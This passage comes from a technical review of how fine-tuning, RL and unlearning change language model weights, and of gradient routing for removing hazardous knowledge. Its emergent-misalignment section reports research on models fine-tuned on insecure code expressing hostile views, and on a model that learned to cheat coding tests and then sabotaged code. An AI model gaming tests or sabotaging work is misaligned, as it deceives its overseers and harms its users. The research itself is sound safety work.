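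SimNPO's result is the most relevant to outcome-based training. The method removed most of the memorised answers while changing the weights that held them barely more than other weights. As the example $f = (a+b)x$ showed, a gradient needn't be larger for the weights that already produce an output, and it contains no record of which weights learned a fact.

For AlphaEdit and MemFlex, the low precision is partly due to the design of the test. Boglioni and colleagues scattered each group's data over individual weights, so every module contains about the same share of those weights. A method that selects whole modules therefore can't beat chance by choosing some modules over others. The researchers also measured precision inside the edited modules, and it was no higher. But the results are weak evidence of how well such methods would find knowledge that ordinary training had concentrated in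 a few layers or neurons.

Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether the forgotten data could resurface. They fine-tuned each unlearned model to answer questions about a separate group of people, then counted how many of the 100 people in the forget set had their data leaked at least once in 200 attempts. For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a lot, SimNPO less and the oracle least. The researchers take this as a sign that precise unlearning erases knowledge, while imprecise unlearning only hides it. But for phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO, with a precision of at most 0.516, resisted the attack as well as the oracle did, so high precision can't be necessary for robustness, at least against a fairly simple attack.

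The comparison with the oracle is also confounded. The oracle used a different loss from SimNPO and could change only 15% of the eligible weights. Boglioni and colleagues report no control that restricts the same loss to a random 15%, so changing fewer weights may have been enough to prevent the large drop on MMLU. LACUNA also stores the forget and retain sets in separate weights, so the oracle couldn't change the weights assigned to the retain set. Wybitul and colleagues found that a similar separation made unlearning less damaging even for methods that weren't told where anything was stored.

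### Is localisation useless, or are the tools bad?

These experiments may show that knowing where a model stores something doesn't help to change it, or that it would help if current tools could find the right place. The correlations of Hase and colleagues fit both explanations, since causal tracing might just be bad at finding where things are stored. The controlled experiment of Lee and colleagues is much harder to explain by bad tools, because it used no tool to find the location. LACUNA supports the second explanation, but it lacks the random control that made Lee and colleagues' result convincing.

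Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the first reading directly in *Storage Is Not Strategy*. They taught Qwen2.5-7B invented facts through either its original weights or an adapter, a small set of new parameters added to the trained model. Using a localisation score, they correctly identified where the facts were stored in 17 of 18 pairs. They then tried unlearning 36 facts in each place separately, with about the same number of trainable parameters in each. Unlearning through the adapter worked better for 35 of the facts, and the better place to unlearn a fact was the place where it was stored for only 17 of the 36.

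The figure of 17 adds little to the figure of 35 as evidence that where a fact is stored is a poor guide to where to change it. If the adapter held half of the facts, choosing it every time would match the storage place in 18 of 36 cases. The experiment does show that one set of parameters can be so much easier to train that the location of the fact hardly matters. However, it compares only two places, and an adapter is an unusual one.

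Qian and colleagues propose choosing parameters by the expected effect of the update instead. Let $u$ be the direction of the unlearning loss's gradient, and let $P_g$ keep only the entries that belong to a group of parameters $g$. A small step restricted to that group changes any other loss $\ell$ by about

$$\Delta \ell \approx -\eta\,(P_g\nabla\ell)\cdot(P_gu)$$

This is the coupling between behaviours described earlier, limited to one part of the network. The score is higher for groups in which the step is expected to cause a lot of forgetting, little damage to the behaviours to be kept, and little change elsewhere.

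On a version of TOFU, this method, with a later adjustment of the chosen groups, did better than almost all of ten alternatives. But it beat random choice, which ranked third among the ten, by only 0.005 or 0.007, depending on the unlearning loss. WAGLE, one of the localisation methods that Lee and colleagues tested, trailed by 0.14 and 0.30. These margins are rough because Qian and colleagues combined results from separate runs.

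On the 7-billion-parameter LACUNA model, by contrast, choosing parameters at random ranked ninth of ten methods with one loss and last with another, so the choice of parameters clearly mattered. But no method was best with both losses, and one based on causal effects ranked first with the first loss and eighth with the second. Each group of parameters was a column of an MLP output matrix. All the columns contain about the same share of forget-set weights, so the better methods can't have ranked higher by finding columns with more of those weights.

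The first reading has good support for changing what a model answers, but less for removing knowledge so that it doesn't come back. For removal, the results of Guo and colleagues suggest that where the change is made can matter. An experiment that combined the strengths of these studies could settle much of this. Researchers would use the same loss to make a model unlearn the same data, once by changing the weights that hold it and once by changing an equally large random set. They would then try to recover the data through new question formats and retraining.

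Even a clear result might not apply to cheating on tests. Hase and colleagues caution that short factual prompts test a basic form of knowledge and that other kinds may behave differently. A habit of editing test files probably involves many steps and has no single right answer to trace. Boglioni and colleagues add that ordinary models may not store things in a well-defined place. For sensitive data, they suggest confining what the model memorises to chosen parameters during training, so that nobody has to search for it later.

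## What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change inside a model

Researchers can also compare a model before and after ordinary outcome-based training to see which parts change when the training isn't restricted to particular ones. The simplest way is to count the weights that changed.

### How many weights change

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured how many weights changed in public models trained with GRPO, direct preference optimisation (DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses) and several other methods. Reinforcement learning changed roughly 5–30% of the weights, while supervised fine-tuning changed 85–94%. Even after about 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, only 14% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights had changed.

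Reinforcement learning changed a similar share of the weights in nearly every weight matrix, and only the normalisation layers hardly changed. The changed weights weren't concentrated in any layer, head or MLP, so the training did not change only the relevant component.

The changed weights were still far from random. When the researchers repeated two training runs and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, the models ended up with almost the same weights as before and scored slightly better on average. In two runs that differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance.

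Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the weight changes are sparse mainly because the model is trained on text it already finds likely; reward doesn't seem to be what keeps them sparse. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful responses left 91% of the weights unchanged, whereas DPO on responses unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged.

### Changes too small to store

Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually run these models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can't represent a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's value. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models with GRPO and found that about 99% of the parameters had a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value.

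At the learning rate used, the Adam optimiser moves a weight by about 0.000003 per step. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its rounded value changes, which takes around 26 steps in the same direction. The training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where these small movements add up.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised the learning rate, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also objected that Mukherjee and colleagues had treated two weights as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001, which can miss real changes in weights smaller than about 0.002. Using a test suited to bfloat16, they found that reinforcement learning left 36–92% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning mostly left 0.6–19% unchanged. Reinforcement learning therefore changes fewer weights, but training may still have acted on the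 weights that stayed the same.

Rounding doesn't explain why the visible changes keep appearing in the same places. Zhu and colleagues compared five versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on different data with different algorithms. In the layer they report in detail, any two versions shared 55–60% of the weights that either had changed, compared with 37–47% expected by chance. The researchers then rearranged the weights in two layers of another model in a way that left its outputs unchanged. In those layers, the overlap with an ordinary training run fell to chance, while it stayed high in the other layers. The outcome therefore can't have determined where the changes appeared.

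Two reinforcement learning runs can alter many of the same weights but move them in unrelated directions. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the updates of two models trained by reinforcement learning were nearly orthogonal at every layer, so knowing one update would hardly help to predict the other.

### Fewer changed weights and fewer lost skills

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may preserve a model's other abilities because it changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, confirm that it preserves them better but disagree about the reason. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. For the same improvement on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

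The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model on the new task, which measures how much their output probabilities differ. It explained 71% of the variance in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image classifier. Neither the size nor the sparsity of the weight changes consistently predicted forgetting.

The classifier shows why this might be. It first learned to recognise digits and items of clothing. Shenfeld and colleagues then trained it to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even digit as a correct answer for an even image. If the model answers 4 for an image of a 4, reinforcement learning does not push it towards 8, because 4 is already correct. The supervised labels could push it towards 8, because they were chosen arbitrarily from the correct answers. When the researchers instead chose the correct labels that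 required the smallest change in the model's probabilities, supervised fine-tuning made the model forget even less about recognising clothing than reinforcement learning did.

Reinforcement learning starts from responses the model already gives and makes some of them more likely, so it can cause less unintended change even without identifying the right component. This may help less with a model that cheats on nearly every problem, because removing the cheating requires a large change in its outputs.

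### Training a random one percent

The reward does not seem to single out particular weights, since training a random selection can work as well as training all of them. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) took Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, drew a random 1% of the weights in each matrix, and froze the rest. They then trained the models with GRPO on maths problems or on sorting names. They repeated this with 20 different random subsets, and nearly all the subsets matched or beat full training.

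Any two subsets shared about 0.5% of their combined weights, as expected for random draws. Performance held up reasonably well down to about 0.05% of the weights but fell sharply at 0.01%, which is about 49,000 weights in the smaller model and 150,000 in the larger.

The researchers explain this by arguing that only a few directions in parameter space matter for the model's outputs. For a small step $\Delta$, the KL divergence between the old and new model is about

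$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^T F\,\Delta$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, is the average of $gg^T$ over the model's own responses, and $g$ is the gradient of a response's log-probability. Each eigenvector of $F$ is a direction in parameter space, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly a step in that direction changes the outputs.

The argument assumes that the steps are small and that the largest $r$ eigenvalues account for nearly all of the total, where $r$ is much smaller than the number of parameters $d$. It also assumes that each of the $r$ directions is spread over many weights, so that no entry exceeds $\mu/\sqrt d$ for some constant $\mu$. A large enough random subset of weights then contains part of each of these directions and can produce nearly the same change in the outputs as the full set.

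In the simplest case, only one direction matters and it gives every weight the same influence, so the output depends only on the sum of the changes. Training 1% of the weights can produce the same sum if each moves 100 times as far. The best learning rates fit this pattern at 1% of the weights (100 times the normal rate) and at 0.1% (1,000 times). The pattern does not hold at 0.01%, where the best rates were 1,000 and 4,000 times the normal rate instead of 10,000.

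The evidence for a small $r$ is weak. Adewuyi and colleagues estimated it at about 44 from 150 gradients of the 0.5-billion-parameter model on the sorting task. But 150 gradients can span at most 150 dimensions, so the estimate had to be tiny compared with the model's 490 million parameters. They say this value explains why performance falls when the share of weights drops below about 0.01%, but that share is 49,000 weights, more than a thousand times 44. The proof allows for a gap because the number of weights needed also depends on $\mu$, which they did not measure.

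A small $r$ would be consistent with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that the total change to each weight matrix has nearly full rank. A single direction in the space of all parameters can have full rank when written as a matrix, as the identity matrix does.

The experiment shows that many different sets of weights are enough to earn the reward, so a successful run is poor evidence that the trained weights already held the relevant skill. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that unlearning worked about as well in randomly chosen neurons as in those that held the knowledge.

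Adewuyi and colleagues compared only the scores of the 20 trained models, so the experiment doesn't show that the models compute their answers in the same way. Models trained by changing different weights can agree on the training task and still differ on other inputs, as in the example of unlearning through neuron A or neuron B. The researchers also suspect, but did not test, that training a random subset of the weights causes more forgetting than training all of them. Both models were small, and harder tasks may require training a larger share of the weights.

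### What happens to toxic neurons

Weight counts don't show what the changes do. Studies of DPO come closer to this by asking what happens to the neurons behind one unwanted behaviour, the writing of toxic text. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(y^+) - r(y^-)]\big), \qquad r(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

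Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the probabilities under the model being trained and a frozen copy of the original. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. The loss depends only on outputs, so DPO is outcome-based.

In 2024, Andrew Lee and colleagues studied how direct preference optimization (DPO) reduces toxicity in GPT-2 Medium. They found MLP neurons whose output weights promote swear words and insults. DPO hardly changed those weights, but it made small changes in earlier layers that reduced the neurons' activity. The neurons were still there, and the researchers could make the model toxic again.

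In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested how much of DPO's effect comes from quietening toxic neurons in GPT-2 Medium and three larger models. They trained a probe to find a direction for toxicity in the final layer, and picked the 256 neurons whose output weights were most closely aligned with it. They then set the activations of those neurons in the original model to their average values after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by quietening these neurons, this change alone should have removed most of the toxicity.

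| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Toxicity with only the 256 neurons patched | Share of DPO's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

The rest of the reduction came from small shifts in the activations of neurons throughout the MLPs. Between 52% and 58% of the neurons moved the residual stream away from the toxicity direction, and the others moved it towards toxicity. The model became less toxic because the combined effect away from toxicity was somewhat larger.

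How much a neuron's activation shifted was unrelated to how toxic its output weights were, with correlations of at most 0.004. This is surprising because the factor $u_i \cdot g$ in the gradient for a neuron's input weights seems to imply that training will reduce the activations of toxic neurons more than those of others. One possible explanation is that changes in earlier layers alter the input to every later neuron, and that these indirect shifts are much larger than the direct ones. A correlation over hundreds of thousands of neurons could also miss an effect on a few hundred, but the patching results suggest that such an effect would explain little.

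Yang and colleagues sort the neurons that reduced toxicity into four groups, by whether their output weights point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activation before DPO was positive or negative. Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO in two models and nearly as much in the other two. This confirms that the reduction is spread out, but the groups aren't four separate mechanisms. They are the four possible combinations of the two properties, among neurons the researchers had already selected for reducing toxicity.

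Yang and colleagues also changed the activations of about 55% of the neurons in the original models, each by only 1%, in whichever direction reduced toxicity. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did, though the models did slightly worse on a measure of text quality.

The result depends partly on treating toxicity as a single direction. With three directions for different kinds of toxic language in GPT-2 Medium, about three quarters of the neurons pointed towards toxicity along at least one direction and away from it along another. DPO could therefore look more selective if toxicity were described better.

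The two studies disagree about how DPO suppresses toxicity, but both found that DPO barely changes the neurons' output weights. Yang and colleagues think a small disturbance anywhere in the network could therefore bring the toxicity back, though they did not test this.

### Changes to one mechanism

Training sometimes makes a more compact change. According to Yang and colleagues, Jain and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning small models on artificial tasks often adds a "wrapper", a localised change in the later layers. The original ability remains underneath, and a little further training can bring it back. Training here selects an identifiable mechanism, but that mechanism is new and controls the old ability rather than producing it.

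Nikhil Prakash and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning had improved an existing circuit in Llama-7B, which tracks where objects are, for example that the apple is in box F. Versions of the model fine-tuned on arithmetic did better at this task than the original but used essentially the same circuit. By moving activations from one model into the other, the researchers traced much of the improvement to the part of the circuit that handles an object's position in the text. This is good evidence that training can strengthen one step of a computation. The researchers studied only this task, so their results don't show how much else in the model changed.

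### Emergent misalignment

A compact change inside a model can also affect its behaviour broadly. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

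"Emergent Misalignment" found that a model fine-tuned on insecure code became broadly misaligned, but a model trained on the same code didn't when the user asked for it for a computer security class. Both models were trained to imitate the same outputs, so insecure code alone can't explain the effect. In the first case, the data also fit the more general pattern of an assistant that harms its users.

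Researchers at OpenAI later used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after such training. They found several directions associated with morally questionable characters. One of these, which they called the toxic persona, had an especially strong effect. Adding it to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations reduced them. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour.

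Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found something similar in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They took a direction from one misaligned model and removed it from the activations of others trained on different harmful data. The misaligned answers largely disappeared in those models too. In another model, they trained only nine very small adapters. Six seemed to contribute to misalignment in general, and two only to bad advice on the topic of the training data.

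In terms of the coupling formula, many behaviours depend on the same direction. That direction is easy to identify, but training that strengthens it for one behaviour affects all of them. Preventative steering tries to avoid this by supplying such a direction artificially during training, so that training is less likely to build it into the weights.

In follow-up work, the same group trained a model to give bad medical advice while penalising any change in its answers on other subjects. The model learned this narrow change and behaved normally elsewhere. Without the penalty, training produced a general change that also affected answers on other subjects. The general change reached a lower loss than the narrow one for the same size of weight change.

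A model that learns to cheat through reinforcement learning can also begin to misbehave in other ways. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests and then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's real training runs. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals, and sabotage code when working as an agent. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chats, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

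When the researchers instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still learned to cheat, but the broader misbehaviour mostly disappeared. The reward was the same in both versions, so the difference came from whether the prompt presented cheating as forbidden or allowed.

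## Sending chosen training data to chosen parameters

In ordinary training, the developer chooses the data and the loss function, and the optimiser and starting weights determine which parameters change. Gradient routing lets the developer also choose which parameters each piece of data may change. The loss function still depends only on outputs and is not changed.

### Blocking part of the gradient

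Backpropagation finds the derivative of the loss with respect to a number $v$ inside the network by adding up the effects of $v$ on the numbers computed directly from it. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, multiplies each term of that sum by a weight that the developer sets:

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha^{i}_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u(z_i)}{\partial v}$$

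Here $z_i$ is a training example, $u$ runs over the numbers computed directly from $v$, and $\alpha^i_{(v,u)}$ is the weight for that example on the connection from $v$ to $u$. The tilde marks a derivative altered by routing. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. A weight of 0 stops the gradient at that connection. In practice, Cloud and colleagues set weights in only a few layers and use the same weights for all examples of one kind.

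This takes one extra line of code. If `out` is a layer's output and `m` is a mask of ones and zeros, the next layer receives

```
m * out + (1 - m) * out.detach()
```

`detach()` returns the same numbers, but backpropagation treats them as constants. The two terms add up to `out`, so the forward pass doesn't change. In the backward pass, the gradient reaches the layer only through the entries where the mask is 1.

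In the model $f = (a+b)x$, with $x = 1$, a target of 2 and starting weights of $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0$, ordinary training splits the missing 0.5 equally between the two weights. If the developer uses a mask to stop the gradient at $ax$, then $a$ stays at 1.5 and $b$ rises to 0.5. Both solutions give an output of 2, and the mask determines which one training reaches.

### Digits and California

Cloud and colleagues tried this on a small autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and then rebuilds the picture. Pictures of 0–4 could train the encoder only through the top 16 numbers, and pictures of 5–9 only through the bottom 16. To see what the bottom 16 numbers contained, they trained a separate decoder to rebuild all ten digits from them. The decoder's average error was 0.08 on 5–9 and 0.32 on 0–4. It produced nearly the same picture for every digit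 from 0 to 4.

Routing produced this split only when the researchers also penalised the total size of the 32 numbers. When they trained an autoencoder on 5–9 alone, with no penalty, a decoder could rebuild 0–4 from its encoding just as well as 5–9, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes. Keeping data away from part of the network therefore doesn't keep information about those data out of it. The penalty alone didn't produce the split either, and gave an error of 0.13 on both groups.

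Cloud and colleagues routed a single token in a language model with 303 million parameters. Wherever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradient in layers 6–18 on every dimension of the residual stream except one. After training, they ranked all tokens by how closely the direction that predicts each one aligns with that dimension. "California" came first, and the top ten included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. Adding a single number to that dimension steered the model towards writing about California.

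### Expand, route, ablate

Routing can also prepare a capability for removal. Cloud and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. Expand: add new neurons with random weights to some layers.
2. Route: train the whole model from scratch, but on chosen tokens of the forget set, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers. It can even go below zero, so that these neurons get worse at predicting the tokens.
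3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then fine-tune very briefly on the retain set to repair the damage.

They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The model was meant to forget the stories that mention a forest, tree or woodland, about 20% of the data. For comparison, they trained a model from scratch without these stories (data filtering) and tried RMU, a method that scrambles activations. They then retrained the models on 64 of the forget stories to check whether each removal lasted.

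When every forget story had a label, filtering resisted retraining best. RMU initially raised the loss on forget stories the most, but retraining undid most of that increase. Expand-route-ablate did about as well as RMU after retraining, once the researchers corrected for the general damage it had done to the model. When some forget stories had no label, expand-route-ablate beat all the alternatives, including filtering, but the model got worse on other stories as the researchers routed more data.

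The larger test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP dimensions in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these dimensions raised the loss by 1.69 on a collection of texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion alone did not harm biology more than other text. After 32 steps of fine-tuning on web text and some retraining on two of the biology texts, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 above it on web text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation hardly changed the biology figure, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

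### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) traces some of these problems to where the mask is applied. If the developer blocks the gradient at a neuron's activation, the neuron's input weights stop learning from the forget set, but its output weights keep learning from it, because their gradient, $a_i\,g$, doesn't pass through the activation. Knowledge can therefore leak into the rest of the network. The block also cuts the signal to earlier layers, including parameters that are supposed to learn from these data.

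Their version, selective gradient masking, computes all the gradients normally and then sets the unwanted ones to zero just before the weights change. The developer reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the forget set. What happens next depends on the label:

| Training data | Forward pass | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget | Whole network | Reserved ones only |
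| Labelled as retain | Reserved parameters set to zero | All the others |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All |

Switching the reserved parameters off on retain data teaches the model to manage without them, so that deleting them later does less damage.

Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They reserved one of 32 heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer for Spanish, and deliberately left some of the Spanish data unlabelled. With filtering, the model learned Spanish from even a small unlabelled share. With masking, its Spanish improved much more slowly as the unlabelled share rose. When 1% was unlabelled, the masked model ended up nearly as bad at Spanish as one that had never seen any. Its English was slightly worse than the filtered model's, about equal to what the filtered model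 had reached after 80% of its training.

Leakage measures how much Spanish the permanent parameters learned from unlabelled data. It is the number of Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to match the masked model's loss after ablation, divided by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens the masked model saw. One masked model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens and, after ablation, was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000, so its leakage was about 0.007. With filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

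Leakage fell steadily as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. This is encouraging, but the model sizes span only a factor of eight, and English and Spanish share few words, which probably makes them easier to separate than most pairs of subjects.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

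Biology is harder to separate from related subjects. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. They used Wikipedia's topic classifier to label the biology articles, which contain 3.7% of the tokens. They compared masking with two filters, one that removes only biology and a stricter one that also removes medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

The compute penalty measures lost performance. A penalty of 5% means an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 5% less training. The last column of the table shows how much biology text was needed to retrain each model to an ordinary model's level.

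| Method | Penalty on general knowledge | Penalty on related subjects | Biology tokens to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out biology | −10% | 7% | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | −15% | 67% | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 5% | 38% | 92 million |

The filtered models did better than an ordinary model on general knowledge because they were trained on other articles in place of the removed ones. On biology, all three methods had penalties of at least 95%, and masking had the highest at 99%. Shilov and colleagues report masking's penalty on general knowledge as 5% in one place and 6% in another. Relearning took 13 million tokens after RMU, about a seventh as many as after masking.

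A damaged model might relearn slowly because it is worse at everything. To check this, the researchers stopped training the filtered models early, when they were as bad at general knowledge as the masked model, and retrained them on biology. In this comparison, the masked model relearned about as fast as the filtered model trained without biology articles. It recovered faster at the start, so some of the biology was probably only superficially hidden, but the rest took long enough to relearn that it had probably never been in the remaining parameters.

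The reserved parameters held little biology knowledge. Before ablation, the model already had an 85% penalty on biology, so masking had mostly prevented it from learning the subject well. That is fine for a developer who only wants to remove biology knowledge. A developer who also wants a capable model for trusted researchers could use a looser version of the method that also lets biology text change the embeddings and the MLP output weights. With this version and more reserved neurons, the penalty on biology was 30% before ablation and 88% after it.

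### Why not just filter the data?

A developer who can label the data could delete the labelled examples instead of sending them to chosen parameters. Deletion is usually better when the labels are complete and accurate, because it leaves nothing to ablate and frees up training time. But labels are rarely that good. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology texts, but fewer than half of the texts it flags are hazardous, and filtering with it would remove over 8% of the training data.

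The argument for routing rests on absorption, the tendency of related but unlabelled data to update the part of the network reserved for the labelled data. Cloud and colleagues explain that training on labelled data builds useful features in the reserved part, and that these features are also active on related unlabelled data. There they reduce the error, so training does less to build the same features in the rest of the network.

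The model with two paths, $f = a_1b_1 + a_2b_2$, shows how strong this effect can be. The developer will delete the path $a_1b_1$ and keep $a_2b_2$. All four weights start at 0.1, and the target is 1. Half of the examples are labelled and train only the deletable path, while the other half train both. The deletable path's product therefore grows at twice the percentage rate of the permanent one's, and they end at about 0.90 and 0.10. Deleting the first path removes about 90% of what the model learned. If the developer had filtered out the labelled half instead, the permanent path would have reached 1 by itself.

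In the single-layer model $f = (a+b)x$, starting from zero, the same procedure leaves a third of the output in the permanent weight. It leaves more because a weight's gradient there doesn't grow with the strength of its path, so the deletable part's early lead doesn't make it grow faster. The amount of labelled data also matters. With only 10% labelled, the permanent path in the two-path model would keep about 0.40. Both calculations assume that labelled and unlabelled examples need exactly the same feature, which is the best case for absorption.

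There is some direct evidence that this happens in language models. Shilov and colleagues fed English and Spanish, without any masking, to a bilingual model trained with perfect labels, and measured the gradient in each group of parameters relative to the size of the weights. Spanish produced much larger gradients in the reserved parameters than English did, and larger ones there than in the permanent parameters. But the permanent parameters received nearly as much gradient from Spanish as from English, so on this measure one would expect more leakage than the experiments found. The researchers suggest that the direction of the gradients also matters.

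DEMix, by contrast, gives each kind of data its own MLP and uses only that MLP on those data. When Cloud and colleagues left some forget stories unlabelled with this method, deleting the forget MLP didn't remove the capability, because the unlabelled stories had trained only the retain MLP. This supports their explanation that the reserved part has to be active on unlabelled data to absorb them.

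Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested absorption in a model with 800 million parameters. They added a small module to each MLP for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on one of these subjects always updates its own module and updates the shared parameters half the time. With only half the training data labelled, the model without the relevant modules was as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering. They attribute the difference to absorption but say they haven't tested this directly.

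With complete labels, filtering worked about as well as the modules, and so did training the model without these subjects and then adding an adapter for each one. But the modules required much less training than filtering, which needs a separate training run for each combination of subjects that a developer wants to offer. They also combined better than the adapters, which generally made one another worse when the researchers switched on several at once.

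### Knowledge that is already in the model

All of these methods start before the model has learned what the developer wants to remove. They control where training stores information but can't locate information the model has already learned. In LACUNA, Boglioni and colleagues used this control to place personal data in known weights by masking gradients. If a developer applied the same masks to a finished model, training on new hazardous text would change only the reserved parameters, and the old knowledge would stay where it was.

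Continued training may move some of what a model has already learned. Wybitul and colleagues found that masking separated the biology activations even when it started partway through pretraining, though only in small models.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) attempts this with already trained mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Its method, REX, finds the eight experts in each layer that the router favours most for hazardous text compared with general text. It adds a copy of each and weakens the original. In further training, hazardous text updates only the copies, and general text updates only the original experts, with the copies switched off. Extra loss terms train the router to send hazardous text to the copies and keep general text away from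 them. The developer can then delete the copies.

The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. The table gives scores for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the three models they tested, before and after ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens from which the life-science material had been removed.

| Version of the model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
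|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU only | 41.6% | 78.8% |
| Copies deleted | 62.9% | not tested |
| Copies deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| The same, but with the copies put back for fine-tuning and deleted again afterwards | 32.4% | 42.8% |

Deleting the copies removed only about a third of the score above chance. Most of the hazardous knowledge was still in the remaining parameters, and RMU had to suppress it. Jin and colleagues tested gradient masking without the rest of the training procedure on another model, Intern-S2. After deletion, that model scored 68.4%, compared with 64.3% for the full procedure and 83.4% originally. They point out that masking keeps new hazardous knowledge out of the original experts but doesn't act on the knowledge already in them.

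The deletion removed something specific. When the researchers instead deleted the same number of randomly chosen original experts from Intern-S2, the score hardly changed. In Qwen3.5, putting the copies back raised the score from 32.4% to 80.8%. But much of the knowledge stayed in its old place, although "relocating", the word Jin and colleagues use, suggests that it left.

They emphasise the rise from 32.4% to only 42.8%. Scores for the two ordinary unlearning methods that had removed the most without ruining the model each rose by about 34 points. This result applies to a developer who fine-tunes the model with the copies in place and deletes them before release. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the copies, and the closest test of their situation is fine-tuning after deletion. That brought the score back to 63.0%, even though the data contained no life science. This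 is still better than RMU alone, but the removal is far from permanent.

### A removable part for every document

Reserving separate neurons for each subject works for a handful of subjects but not for millions of documents. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) instead let documents share removable neurons in different combinations. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each MLP has 500 neurons that are always active and a pool of 8,000 others, called sinks. A random-number generator seeded with the article's title picks 100 sinks to switch on for that article. Two articles therefore share about one sink per layer on average.

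The developer doesn't mask any gradients here. Inactive sinks get no gradient anyway, and the shared neurons can learn from every article. Ghosal and colleagues argue that facts from a single article still end up in its sinks because training on other articles constantly overwrites what the shared neurons learn about it, whereas each sink is active for only one article in 80. Once the sinks predict a fact, no error remains to train the shared neurons on it. This is close to absorption, except that the sinks' initial advantage comes from less interference instead of from labels.

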